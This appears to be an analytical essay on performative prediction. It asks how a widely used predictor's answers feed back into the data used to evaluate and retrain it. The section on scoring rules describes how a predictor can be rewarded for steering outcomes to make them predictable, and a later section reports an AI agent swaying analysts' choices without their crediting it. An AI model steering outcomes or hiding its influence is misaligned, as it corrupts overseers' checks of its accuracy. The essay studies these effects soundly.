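# Whether any observation made after deployment can be certified free of a widely used predictor's influence

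## How a predictor's answers get into the data used to check and retrain it

A predictor is a system that answers questions about the world, usually with a probability or a number, and takes no other action. One example is a hospital's readmission score, which uses a patient's record to compute the chance that the patient will be back soon after discharge. Another is an assistant that answers factual questions for a billion people, if it does nothing else. Developers train a predictor by adjusting its internal settings until its answers fit a body of past records. The predictor is deployed once people or machines outside the developer can read its answers and act on them. Developers keep collecting records after deployment. They compare new outcomes with the predictor's answers to check its accuracy, and from time to time they retrain it on fresher data.

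Checking and retraining a predictor usually rest on the assumption that the outcome would have been the same whatever the predictor had answered. That holds for an eclipse, but often not for a patient, a borrower or a driver, because someone acts on the answer. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it changes the outcome it is about. In the paper's example, a bank's model estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the applicant defaults, the default goes into the bank's records, and the next version of the model is trained on it.

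A performative prediction can make the outcome it predicts less likely or more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. A high readmission score is self-defeating when it prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital. A high mortality score can become self-fulfilling, because doctors may respond to it by withdrawing life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies.

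Researchers usually draw such routes as a causal graph, in which each quantity is a node and an arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B. For the readmission score, the arrows run from the score to a nurse's follow-up call, then to the patient's health, the readmission, the hospital's records, the next training set and the next score. An event is downstream of an answer if a chain of arrows leads from the answer to the event, so the readmission is downstream of the score but the patient's age is not. To work out the effects of an answer, researchers imagine setting it to q by hand, written do(answer = q), and follow the arrows from there. Looking up the patients who happened to receive the score q would not isolate those effects, because those patients were sicker or healthier to begin with.

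Perdomo and colleagues treat deployment as an intervention of this kind and compare the data that different deployed models would produce. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) adds the case in which no model is deployed, which their framework omits. It includes a binary variable D in the graph, where do(D = 1) gives the outcomes with the system in use and do(D = 0) gives the outcomes without it. Once a predictor is in use everywhere, its developer collects only outcomes with D = 1.

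A predictor's answer can also affect which facts get recorded without changing the facts themselves, an influence called selection. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, describe software that predicts where crime will be high. The police send extra patrols there and so record more crime, which makes the forecast look right even if the amount of crime did not change. The effect is starker in lending, where a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so the applicants its model turned down leave no repayment record.

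### The queue

A small example shows what retraining does to a self-defeating forecast. Suppose that 100 people would be waiting at an office at noon if nobody published a forecast. Once a forecast is up, some people read it and stay away, and the queue is 100 minus half the forecast. The predictor learned from records made before deployment, so it starts by forecasting 100. Retraining takes the crudest possible form: the next forecast equals the last count. (The half-people are averages over many days.)

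| Forecast | People who come | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 75 | 25 |
| 75 | 62.5 | 12.5 |
| 62.5 | 68.75 | 6.25 |
| after many rounds: 66.7 | 66.7 | 0 |

The error halves each time, and the forecast settles where q = 100 − q/2, at about 66.7. This forecast is self-consistent, meaning it is still correct after people have read it and reacted, so a developer who checks it against the counts will find nothing wrong. But 100, the length of the queue without a forecast, never appears in the data again, and 66.7 underestimates it by a third. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, liken such resting points to echo chambers because the data collected there give no reason to change the model, though a better one may exist.

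The 100 is missing from the records, but simple arithmetic can sometimes recover it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies outcomes that equal a fixed signal plus a multiple of the forecast. In the queue example, the signal is 100 and the multiple is −0.5. Three successive forecasts are enough to recover both. The forecast changes by −50, from 100 to 50, and then by +25, from 50 to 75. Dividing the second change by the first gives −0.5, the strength of the reaction to the forecast. Adding half of the first forecast to the 50 people who came then gives the signal, 100.

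This method works only while the undisturbed queue and the reaction to the forecast stay the same. Suppose that a neighbouring office closes after the first count and the undisturbed queue grows from 100 to 110. The second count is then 85 instead of 75, the ratio comes out at −0.7, and the same arithmetic gives an undisturbed queue of 120, which was never correct. The mistake cannot be detected from the three numbers alone. Hardt makes the general point that once the signal or the reaction drifts, successive changes no longer isolate the reaction without further knowledge of the drift. The method also stops working once the forecast settles at 66.7, because there are no more changes to compare.

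In Hardt's model, retraining preserves the proportions between queues if people react equally strongly to forecasts everywhere. Three offices with undisturbed queues of 100, 60 and 30 would settle at 66.7, 40 and 20, so a developer could still tell which office is busiest. But if the 100-person queue shrinks by 0.9 people for every person forecast, while visitors to the 60-person office ignore forecasts, the two queues settle at about 53 and 60, and both the ratio and the order are wrong.

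### From public prediction to performative prediction

The worry that predictions change what they predict is much older than machine learning. King and Mertens recount John Venn's remark in 1866 that publishing generalisations about people's behaviour may change it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued from this idea that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would alter the economy it described and so invalidate itself. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) takes a standard example from the philosopher Roger Buck's 1963 work, in which an economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and switch their land to other uses, so the glut never comes and the price may even rise.

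Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, answered Morgenstern's pessimism with a theorem, and Herbert Simon applied the same reasoning to election polls that year. Grunberg and Modigliani separated private predictions, which change nothing because no outsider hears them, from public ones, and asked whether some public prediction could come true despite the reaction to it. Suppose the function R gives the outcome for each published forecast, with both between 0 and 1. If R is drawn as a curve in a square, with forecasts along the bottom and outcomes up the side, the diagonal marks the points where outcome equals forecast. A curve that runs from the left edge to the right edge without a break must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is self-consistent. In the queue example, that forecast is 66.7.

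The proof is sound, and the later objections concern its premises. Harel collects cases in which the curve has breaks. In a town of ten voters, a candidate's share can only move in steps of 10%, and some shoppers who would pay $39.99 refuse to pay $40. Small steps matter little in a large electorate. A jump in behaviour is more serious, because the curve can pass from one side of the diagonal to the other without meeting it. If 90 people come to the office whenever the forecast is below 70 and only 40 come otherwise, no forecast is self-consistent, and retraining makes the forecast alternate between 40 and 90. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty that a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

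Palacio-Vera (2023) argues in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that to compute a self-consistent forecast, the forecaster has to know R, including how far the public will believe the forecast. A correct forecast might therefore exist without anyone being able to find it.

Retraining offers a way round this, and Perdomo and colleagues go beyond the economists in showing how. They replaced the single published figure with a model that makes many predictions about many people, and let the whole distribution of the data depend on which model is in use. They proved that repeated retraining finds a stable model even if nobody knows in advance how people will react, provided that the measure of error is well behaved and that small changes to the model cause small enough changes in the data. The queue meets the second condition because each extra person in the forecast keeps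 only half a person away. If each extra person in the forecast kept more than one away, the swings would grow with every round of retraining.

More than one forecast can be self-consistent. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability of a run on a bank, which readers consult before deciding whether to withdraw their money. With the reaction the paper specifies, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. If the newspaper covered many such banks and kept refitting its forecast to the share that suffered runs, the result would depend on its first forecast. A first forecast of 30% would produce runs at about 25% of banks, and further refitting would lower the forecast towards 10%. A first forecast of 70% would produce runs at about 72%, and refitting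 would raise it towards 90%. Two newspapers in identical towns could therefore end with opposite forecasts, each matching the share of banks that suffered runs in its own town.

### Why developers want unaffected data

The most direct reason to want data free of a predictor's influence is to learn what would have happened without it. Suppose that 40 in 100 similar patients would return to hospital without extra care, and 20 in 100 would return with it. A readmission model trained on old records gives these patients a 40% risk, so they get the extra care, and the new records show that 20% return. If the hospital retrains the model on those records without accounting for the care, the same patients may fall below the threshold for receiving it. The 20% rate is correct for patients who receive the care, but it is dangerous to use that rate to decide who needs it.

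Data free of the predictor's influence are also needed to check its accuracy independently. A self-fulfilling prediction produces no error signal, as King and Mertens stress, so any mistake behind it stays hidden from people and machines. If a mortality model wrongly marks a patient as beyond saving and doctors therefore withdraw treatment, the patient's death counts as a correct prediction. More such records only make the model look better. Exposing the mistake requires patients whose treatment did not depend on the score.

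Developers also want to avoid rewarding a predictor for shaping events, so it matters how they grade forecasts. A proper scoring rule is a grading formula that gives a forecaster the best expected score when he reports exactly what he believes. Under squared error, for example, a forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.21 if he reports 70%, and 0.30 if he exaggerates to 100%. Language models learn to predict text under another proper scoring rule, the logarithmic one.

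The guarantee assumes that the report cannot affect the outcome, which is true for the rain but not for the bank. At the self-consistent forecast of 60% the expected penalty is 0.24, while at 10% and at 90% it is 0.09, because the outcome is easier to predict. The rule thus favours forecasts that make events predictable, and the penalty is the same whether nearly every bank in a town survives or nearly every one fails. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that proper rules can give experts a reason to manipulate the world through their predictions. Oesterheld and colleagues found that the report with the best expected score is generally not even self-consistent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, in which a predictor achieves a low error by fitting the world as it is, from steering, in which it does so by making the world easier to fit. Only learning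 reduces error on outcomes that no answer has affected.

### Why they cannot simply stop collecting

A developer could avoid all this by training only once, on records from before deployment, but the model would then miss later changes that no model caused. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital's population ageing after the model was fitted to earlier patients.

The two kinds of change can also be hard to tell apart. Suppose the settled queue rises from 66.7 to 86.7. The town may have grown, so that the undisturbed queue is now 130 and people react to forecasts as before. Or the undisturbed queue may still be 100 but people now pay little attention to forecasts, so that each person in the forecast keeps away only about 0.15 of a person. Both changes produce the same settled counts, and the old records can't be used to tell which happened because they end before either change.

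With a narrow predictor, one can at least list who saw the forecast. A general assistant answers questions on almost any subject, and people can publish its answers as text that developers then gather to train it. In Hardt's analysis of this loop, if 10% of each new training set is fresh text of the original kind and the other 90% comes from the latest model, the model's distance from the original shrinks by a tenth every round, and any starting error eventually disappears. This result requires the fresh text to come from a source that does not itself shift with the model, which is no longer obvious if the people writing it have spent the year consulting the assistant.

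There are four competing views on whether anyone can identify data free of the predictor's influence after deployment. One is that almost everything recorded after deployment is affected, because the effects of answers spread through people, prices and institutions. Another, which goes back to *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), is that withholding some answers at random yields clean data, since nobody can react to an answer that nobody sees. A more cautious view is that only records from before deployment are safe. The fourth is that influence should be modelled rather than removed. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes such an approach in its Scientist AI, a predictor meant to forecast the effects of its own answers without any reward for bringing them about.

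## What "free of influence" can mean and what a certificate would have to show

People who disagree about whether clean data exist after deployment often mean different things by "clean". Some mean that the predictor played no part in bringing a fact about, while others mean only that it didn't make the fact more or less likely. Some notation helps distinguish these meanings.

Let a be the complete list of answers that a predictor gives to everybody, and let ∅ stand for never deploying it. For a given patient, Y(a) is the outcome if the answers are a, and Y(∅) is the outcome if the predictor is never deployed. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. Only one of them happens, so we can only infer the others. A separate variable, S(a), is 1 if the outcome enters the records when the answers are a, and 0 if it does not.

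In the strictest sense, an outcome is free of influence if it is not downstream of any answer or of the deployment itself. Then Y(a) = Y(∅) for every answer a. But the equality can also hold for an outcome that is downstream. For example, someone who reads a weather forecast and shuts a window changes the air in the room, but a thermometer that rounds to the nearest degree may show 21 whether or not the window is shut.

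A looser meaning requires only that the probabilities stay the same, so that P(Y = y | do(a)) = P(Y = y | do(∅)) for every value y and every list a. Suppose a man checks an app before he tosses a coin. The delay changes the toss and may turn heads into tails, but the probability of heads is still one half. The app's answer causally affects the result, but the result is still as good evidence about coins as any other toss.

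An outcome can also be free of influence from the content of the predictor's answers while depending on the predictor's existence. In symbols, Y(a) = Y(a′) for any two lists of answers, but Y(∅) may differ. For example, the office with the noon queue might buy a screen for its forecasts and close its telephone line to pay for it. If visitors ignore the number on the screen, 110 people come whether it shows 50 or 100, though only 100 would have come if the office had kept the telephone. A developer who worries about steering can use this count, because no choice of forecast would have changed it, but the count doesn't show how long the queue would be without a predictor.

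The remaining meaning is freedom in selection, which requires that S(a) = S(∅) for every a. An automatic counter at the office door meets this condition because it logs everyone who comes in, even if the number of visitors depends heavily on the forecast. The digital copy of a letter from 1900 may not meet it, even though no forecast altered the letter's words. So either content or selection can be free of influence when the other is not. Bengio and colleagues give selection its own variables in their Scientist AI design.

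These distinctions are harder to draw when the outcome is a state of mind. Kim (2026), in *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, considers a system that infers anxiety from a person's language, after which the person's own reports come to agree with it. The system may have been right. It may also have made the person more anxious, changed how the person understands and describes the same feelings, or changed which behaviour an institution recorded. Only the last of these is selection. Where ethics allow, Kim proposes comparing predictions that nobody sees, predictions that somebody sees but does not act on, and predictions that somebody acts on. A clinician who has already read the system's classification can't provide an independent check.

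### What the answers could not have reached

Physics guarantees that a predictor has not affected an event if light could not have travelled from the deployment to the event in time, because no influence travels faster than light. Such an event lies outside the deployment's future light cone. On Earth this guarantee lasts at most about a fifteenth of a second, the time light would need to cover the 20,000 kilometres to the far side of the planet. It lasts about 1.3 seconds on the Moon and a little over four years at the nearest star beyond the Sun. That star's light takes another four years to reach Earth, so for more than eight years after deployment astronomers can collect light that left the star before any influence could have arrived there.

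An influence that could have reached an event may not have done so, but chaos is the reason to think that it usually does. *Predictability* (Lorenz, 1972), the talk that asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas, drew on pairs of computer simulations with slightly different starting points. Small errors in the large features of the weather doubled in about three days, while errors in fine details, such as the positions of single clouds, doubled in hours or less. At one doubling an hour, a small disturbance grows by a factor of about 17 million in a day. Lorenz added, as a less firmly established result, that errors in the details spread to the large features after a day or so.

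Researchers still disagree about how long a disturbance takes to change the weather's course. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smallest disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in the physics-based models it examined. AI weather models lack this rapid growth, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute to training data that leave out small and fast motions. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports that one AI model, GraphCast, made useful forecasts up to 27.5 days ahead, roughly twice the supposed limit, when given specially optimised starting conditions. A disturbance may therefore take a month rather than a fortnight to change the weather's course, but the difference hardly matters to a developer who collects data for years.

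Geography might matter more, because Lorenz left open whether a butterfly's influence could cross the equator, given how differently the tropical atmosphere behaves from the air on either side. He also mentioned an unconfirmed hypothesis that the influence spreads in turbulent air but not in calm air. One hospital's risk score might in principle not affect the weather in the other hemisphere for some time. An assistant with a billion users has readers on both sides of the equator, so its influence can reach both hemispheres without crossing it.

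Someone who leaves home a minute later because they stopped to read a predictor's answer stirs the air differently. Some weeks later, this changes where ice forms on pavements and who breaks a hip, so the answer influences even hospital admissions unrelated to the reader's question. Under the strictest meaning of "free of influence", then, a developer has almost no new observations from Earth left to train on within a few weeks or months of deployment.

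But this kind of ancestry is very weak evidence of bias. Lorenz observed that a butterfly's flap that can cause a tornado can equally well prevent one, and proposed that over the years tiny disturbances change the order of weather events but not how often they occur. By the same reasoning, such disturbances would change which patients fill the wards but not the share of them with broken hips.

Climate researchers rely on the same distinction. They run one climate model many times with the same greenhouse gases and other outside conditions but slightly different starting states. *Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Climate Models* (2026) treats the runs in one regional set as independent and equally likely versions of the same climate after the first five years. *Quantifying internal variability in large-ensemble climate data with the Wasserstein distance* (Yasuda and Kido, 2026) treats the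 average over all runs as the effect of outside conditions, and each run's departure from that average as chaos. By analogy, a developer should worry about a predictor that shifts the average, and can mostly ignore one that only changes which of the possible runs occurs.

Whether a disturbance alters only the details or also the average is an empirical question, though, and the answer can be surprising. UCAR's *Known Issues*, a notice from the American atmospheric research consortium to users of a large set of climate runs, describes five runs made on a supercomputer in Toronto. The change of machine should have altered only the details, but the global mean temperature in these runs was systematically higher than in those on the original machine. The cause was unknown. Differences in compilers or hardware may be responsible, and there was no evidence of a mistake in the procedure.

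The climate researchers noticed because they could compare many runs, which nobody can do with the real atmosphere. Lorenz pointed out that once we disturb the atmosphere, we never learn what it would have done otherwise, and that we can't use the forecast to find out, because doing so assumes the stability in question.

The probabilities stay the same only for someone who cannot calculate where a disturbance will lead. If a predictor could calculate which of two equally accurate wordings would lead to a storm, the storm's probability, given the predictor's information, would depend on which wording it chose. The coin tosser's delay is harmless, and the toss is fair, because nobody can use the delay or the toss to produce a chosen result.

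### Old facts in new records

Some facts pass even the strictest test although people first record them after deployment. The light now arriving from a distant star may have left it centuries ago. The air in an Antarctic ice core has been trapped for thousands of years, and a letter in an archive has the same text it had in 1900. Proofs differ slightly because they may be new, but the predictor's answers cannot change whether a proof's steps follow from one another.

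Measurement reintroduces a little influence. Starlight passes through today's air on its way to the camera, an archivist may ask an assistant to guess an illegible word, and a program that checks proofs may contain a bug. Careful work can keep such errors small. Influence on selection is much harder to exclude, because somebody has to decide where to point the telescope, where to drill, which letters to scan and which conjectures to attempt, and may well have asked the predictor first.

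Suppose an archive holds 1,000 letters from one year, and 100 of them mention a drought. An assistant tells historians that the year was dry, so they scan the drought letters first. When the money runs out, they have scanned 80 of the drought letters and 180 of the other 900. Drought now appears in 80 of 260 scanned letters, or 31%, against a true share of 10%. A model trained on the scans would overestimate how often the letters mention drought by a factor of about three. The archive can fix this by drawing letters at random from its catalogue, but mathematicians can't do the same for conjectures because they have no catalogue of the ones nobody attempted.

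A recent case from cryptography shows the difference between content and selection unusually well. Much of the web's security depends on a few elliptic curves, mathematical objects that the American standards agency NIST published in 2000. Each curve is defined partly by a seed, an arbitrary-looking string of digits. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected that it had picked them to create a secret weakness. The best available explanation was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had derived them from a joke sentence that he later forgot.

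In October 2026 an internal model of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, found the real origin in under half an hour. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes the steps. Claude set the joke aside and tested 34 combinations of random number generators typical of the 1990s. In several seeds the top bits of every block were zero, which had a 1 in 5,810 chance of happening by accident and pointed to one common generator. Claude reconstructed that generator's internal state and ran it backwards to its starting values, which were ten clock times between May 1997 and April 1998.

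The digits of the seeds had been in print for 26 years, so nothing Claude answered could have altered them. But their origin is now on record because of Claude. Text written before October 2026 repeats the story of the joke, and text written afterwards can give the clock times. The new text depends on Claude's answer, but that gives developers no reason to distrust it, because anyone can run the generator from the same clock times and compare its output with the standard. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, did so before announcing that Anthropic's team had won the prize. Selection had also affected this case well before Claude answered. Valsorda had offered the prize three years earlier, which is one reason people were looking into these seeds and not some other forgotten number.

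The case is also an example of a certificate with a tolerance. Even with a known generator, the NSA could have tried many starting times and kept the one it liked, so Valsorda calculated how many options it could have had. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. If the NSA could start at any of them and use any of the first 16 suitable candidates that the generator produced, it had about a billion options, or barely 30 bits of freedom. The known technique for exploiting such a choice needed 70 bits, about a trillion times as many options. So the NSA may have had some influence on the seeds, but too little for that attack.

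The bound depends on its assumptions and covers only the seeds. Roughly half the valid seeds that the generator produced never appeared in the standard, and nobody knows why. The allowance of 16 candidates is meant to account for this. According to Infobae, the origin of the base points of four curves, which are separate from the seeds, also remains unexplained.

### Evidence that an arrow is missing

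The printed standard works as evidence because causes come before their effects. A trustworthy date before deployment permanently rules out the predictor's influence on the content, but not on which content was selected. The date has to be one that nobody could have changed later, such as the date in a widely distributed book, rather than the creation date on an ordinary computer file.

For outcomes that come later, a developer can keep an answer physically locked away until the outcome is recorded. If the lock holds, that answer cannot influence the outcome, but other answers that people read in the meantime still can. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) dealt with this problem in the software that places advertisements on the Bing search engine. To analyse search pages as separate trials, they had to assume that what happens on one page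 does not affect the others. They called this the isolation assumption, by analogy with thermodynamics. But the engine served thousands of pages a second, each slightly changing the satisfaction of a user and a few advertisers, and after a few weeks these changes added up to measurable effects. They concluded that isolation is "only true up to a point" and advised engineers to keep measuring things that would reveal its failure, such as human ratings of the advertisements' relevance.

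Randomisation, by contrast, leaves every route of influence open. If a lottery decides which patients' doctors see the score, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. A difference between their outcomes then measures the effect of showing the score, but not any influence that spills over equally to both groups. A lottery can also be hard to arrange. Bottou and colleagues found it easy to split users at random but not advertisers, because several advertisers compete in every auction, and thought that controlling for both at once was probably impossible.

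Without a date, a lock or a lottery, a developer has to leave an arrow out of the causal graph and justify leaving it out. Sometimes there is a good justification. Bottou and colleagues drew no arrow directly from the engine's click scores to users' clicks, because users never see the scores and react only to the advertisements on the page. They knew this because engineers had built the engine that way. But the researchers did not know the function that turns a person's intentions into clicks, and developers of a general assistant lack the same knowledge about nearly everyone who reads its answers.

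It is rarely possible to tell from records alone whether an arrow belongs in the graph. Bottou and colleagues compared two groups of 2,000 Bing pages. The engine had predicted few clicks on the top advertisement in the first group and many in the second. Users clicked the second advertisement on 6.2% of pages in the first group and 7.5% in the second, so a popular top advertisement seemed to help the one below it. But when the researchers compared pages with similar predictions for the second advertisement, users clicked it less often on the pages where the engine had predicted many clicks on the top one.

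| Predicted clicks on the second advertisement | Top advertisement: few clicks predicted | Top advertisement: many clicks predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Many | 18.1% | 15.6% |

The most likely explanation is that people searching for something to buy click more on every advertisement, which raises both predictions. Bottou and colleagues warned that another, unknown factor could reverse the conclusion again.

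Records can also fail to show an effect. In the earlier hospital example, extra care cut the readmission rate of high-scoring patients from 40% to 20%. Suppose that low-scoring patients get no extra care and also return at a rate of 20%. The records then show the same rate at every score. A developer would find no correlation between score and readmission, even though use of the score halved the rate for high-scoring patients.

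### No effect on anyone, or no effect on average

A randomised trial can test two different claims of no influence. One, which the statistician Ronald Fisher made the basis of his tests in the 1930s, is that the treatment changed nobody's outcome. Suppose the treatment is showing a patient's score to the doctor. Y(1) is the patient's outcome if the doctor sees the score, and Y(0) is the outcome if the hospital withholds it. Fisher's hypothesis is that Y(1) = Y(0) for every patient. Statisticians call it the sharp null because it fills in all the missing potential outcomes. Researchers can then test it by counting how many of the possible random assignments would give a difference at least as large as the one observed.

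Suppose a hospital picks four of eight patients by lottery and shows their doctors the score, and exactly those four patients come back. If the score affected nobody, the same four would have come back whatever the lottery's result. There are 70 ways to choose four patients from eight, so the lottery would have had a 1 in 70 chance of picking those four. That is fair evidence that the score affected somebody. A less striking result would not have been evidence that the score affected nobody, because it would also be consistent with many small effects.

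The other claim is that the average effect is zero, which can be true even if the score affects people in opposite directions. The score may lead to extra care that keeps ten patients in a hundred at home, and alarm another ten into coming back. If half the patients return in both the group with the score and the group without it, the score may have affected nobody. It may also have affected everybody, if all those who returned would otherwise have stayed at home and all those who stayed at home would otherwise have returned. No trial of any size can distinguish these cases, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without the score. Fewer patients can have been affected when the outcome is rare. If 1% return in each group, the score can have changed the outcome for at most 2% of patients.

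Chaos makes the sharp null almost certainly false for outcomes such as hip fractures a few months after deployment. The average null may still hold to many decimal places, so certifying it is more useful. A certificate has to name the group it averages over, because an increase of two points among old patients and a decrease of two points among an equal number of young patients would cancel out in the average for both groups.

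A certificate also has to state a tolerance, because no finite trial can show that an average effect is exactly zero. With n cases in each group and a base rate p (the share of cases in which the outcome happens), the usual 95% margin of error for the difference in rates is 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.5 and n = 10,000, this is about 1.4 percentage points. If the two groups have the same readmission rate, the hospital can rule out only average effects larger than about 1.4 points. If the rates differ by half a point, it can't rule out an effect of 1.9 points.

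| Tolerance at a base rate of 50% | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1.4 percentage points | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 77,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 million |
| 0.01 | 192 million |

Making the tolerance ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many cases. A hospital that discharges 20,000 patients a year could certify a tolerance of 1.4 points after one year, but would need about 190 years to certify 0.1 points. The developer of an assistant with a billion users could assemble the two groups of 1.9 million needed for 0.1 points in a day, if it had some way of learning the outcomes. The developer also has more reason than the hospital to want a small tolerance, because an average effect of 0.1 points across a billion people amounts to a million outcomes.

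For quantities such as waiting times, equal averages don't show that a forecast had no influence. Suppose three people wait 10, 20 and 30 minutes without a forecast, and 5, 20 and 35 minutes with one. The average is 20 minutes both times, but the waits are more unequal with the forecast. The distance that Yasuda and Kido use for climate runs reflects this difference. It is computed by sorting each set from shortest to longest, pairing the waits in order, and averaging the gaps, which here gives (5 + 0 + 5)/3, or about 3.3 minutes. A developer could state a tolerance as a limit on this distance.

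Missing outcomes can cause more error than a small sample. Suppose the hospital loses track of 2% of the patients in each group, perhaps because they went to another hospital. In the worst case, all the missing patients in one group were readmitted and none in the other, which would shift the difference by two points. That is more than the 1.4 points due to chance, and unlike the chance error, it does not shrink as the trial grows. To meet a tolerance of 0.1 points, the hospital would have to trace more than 99.9% of its patients or have good grounds for believing that the score had nothing to do with who went missing.

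Even a perfect trial of this kind compares patients whose doctors saw the score with patients whose doctors did not, in a hospital that uses the score. Comparing either group with Y(∅), the outcome if nobody had deployed the predictor, is much harder. Bottou and colleagues point out that when a model includes everything, the whole world is one large trial and yields a single data point. The developer of a hospital score can partly get round this by introducing it in some hospitals and not in others, which gives as many data points as there are hospitals. This does not work for an assistant that people everywhere already use, because there is no world without it to compare with.

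## The view that almost everything recorded after deployment is affected

The version of this view worth testing is that the predictor's answers shift averages as well as details, and that the shift reaches people who never consult it. Answers change decisions, and those decisions change prices, news and the habits of institutions, which affect everyone. A weaker version is only that nearly every later event has some answer among its causes. Chaos would make that true within months, and most developers could ignore it.

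House prices show how such a chain could run. Property websites such as Zillow publish automatic estimates of home values. Suppose a house would sell for $400,000 without these websites, but one values it at $420,000. The seller asks for more, the buyer has seen the same estimate and resists less, and the house sells for $405,000. The man next door has never visited the website, but when he sells, his agent averages the last three sales nearby, two at $400,000 and one at $405,000, and he gets about $401,670. A lender uses his sale to value a third house, and the tax office may use all of these sales to set next year's bills. The website's developer then retrains the predictor on the sale prices.

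The effect of a single error on each price shrinks as it spreads. The neighbour gains a third of what the first seller gained, and the next seller, whose price draws on the neighbour's, gains a third of that. But if every sale draws on three earlier ones, in a steady market every sale also influences three later ones on average, so the number of affected homes triples at each step.

| Step | Homes reached at this step | Change in each price |
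|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $5,000 |
| 1 | 3 | $1,667 |
| 2 | 9 | $556 |
| 5 | 243 | $21 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 8 cents |

If no home is reached twice, the changes at each step add up to $5,000. In a real market the total would shrink, because buyers also look at the house itself. Either way, one estimate influences tens of thousands of prices, and nobody could detect the effect in most of them.

However, a widely used predictor's errors are rarely isolated. If the website overvalues every house in the district by 5%, all three of the neighbour's comparisons will have sold for $405,000, and his house will too. Influences in the same direction add up instead of fading. This is a bigger concern with a general assistant, because its answers have the same tendencies wherever it is used.

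A predictor can also influence the inputs recorded before the outcome. Fybish and Susnjak point out that a patient who knows that a high readmission score brings extra care may exaggerate his symptoms at discharge. Both the inputs and the outcome in the hospital's record then depend on the predictor.

How much of this matters depends on how strong the links are, and researchers have now measured several of them.

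### From an answer to a decision

The first link can be very strong. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) asked 50 professional analysts to study a dataset with an AI coding agent and advise a fictional farmers' cooperative on whether to keep and expand an advisory programme. The analysts made four choices of method, each between two defensible options. For each choice, a coin toss that the analysts did not know about decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Switching the agent's preference therefore changed the probability that an analyst chose a given option by 72 percentage points.

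A fifth coin toss decided which final recommendation the agent would favour. This had a much smaller effect, about 17 points, which may have been due to chance. Yet the agent's random preferences about method were enough to predict 82% of the analysts' recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent seems to have influenced the advice mainly through the steps that led up to it.

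When the analysts justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent, so their accounts would have been little help in tracing its influence. A developer who later collected their reports as training text would find the agent's reasoning in documents written and signed by humans.

UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI's position in 86% of cases* reports that Anthropic, which ran the trial, acknowledged two limits: the trial covered a single task, and the researchers had deliberately set the agents to favour an option. The agent also wrote code, which a pure predictor would not do. In ordinary use nobody assigns a model's preferences at random, so they may be the same for everyone who uses it, like the website that overvalues every house. Anthropic, reporting on a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, warned that AI's typical analytical choices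 could come to influence what people know about the economy and society.

*Performative Prediction* led to a general measure of this kind of influence. *Performative Power* (2022) defines a firm's performative power as how far it could move people's outcomes by changing its algorithm. Let z(u, a) be the outcome for person u if the firm acts in way a, and let a₀ be what it does now. Then

PP = max over a of the average over u of E|z(u, a₀) − z(u, a)|

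where E is the expected value and a ranges over a stated set of alternatives. The formula averages the size of each person's change, so changes in opposite directions do not cancel. In the earlier example of a hospital score that kept ten patients in a hundred at home and brought another ten back, the average effect was zero, but the hospital's performative power over readmissions, with "show no score" as the alternative, would be 0.2.

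Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured part of the performative power of search engines. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and the researchers collected about 57,000 searches over five months. When the extension moved Google's top result down one place, its clicks fell by 42%. Moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, the top result lost 66% of its clicks. The effect of rank looked larger on Bing, but the participants used Bing too rarely for a precise estimate.

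If people clicked only according to settled preferences, the order of links would make no difference. Large sums can depend on that order. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison services and promoting its own. Still, a click is a small decision, and many people who click a different link will buy the same kettle or learn the same date.

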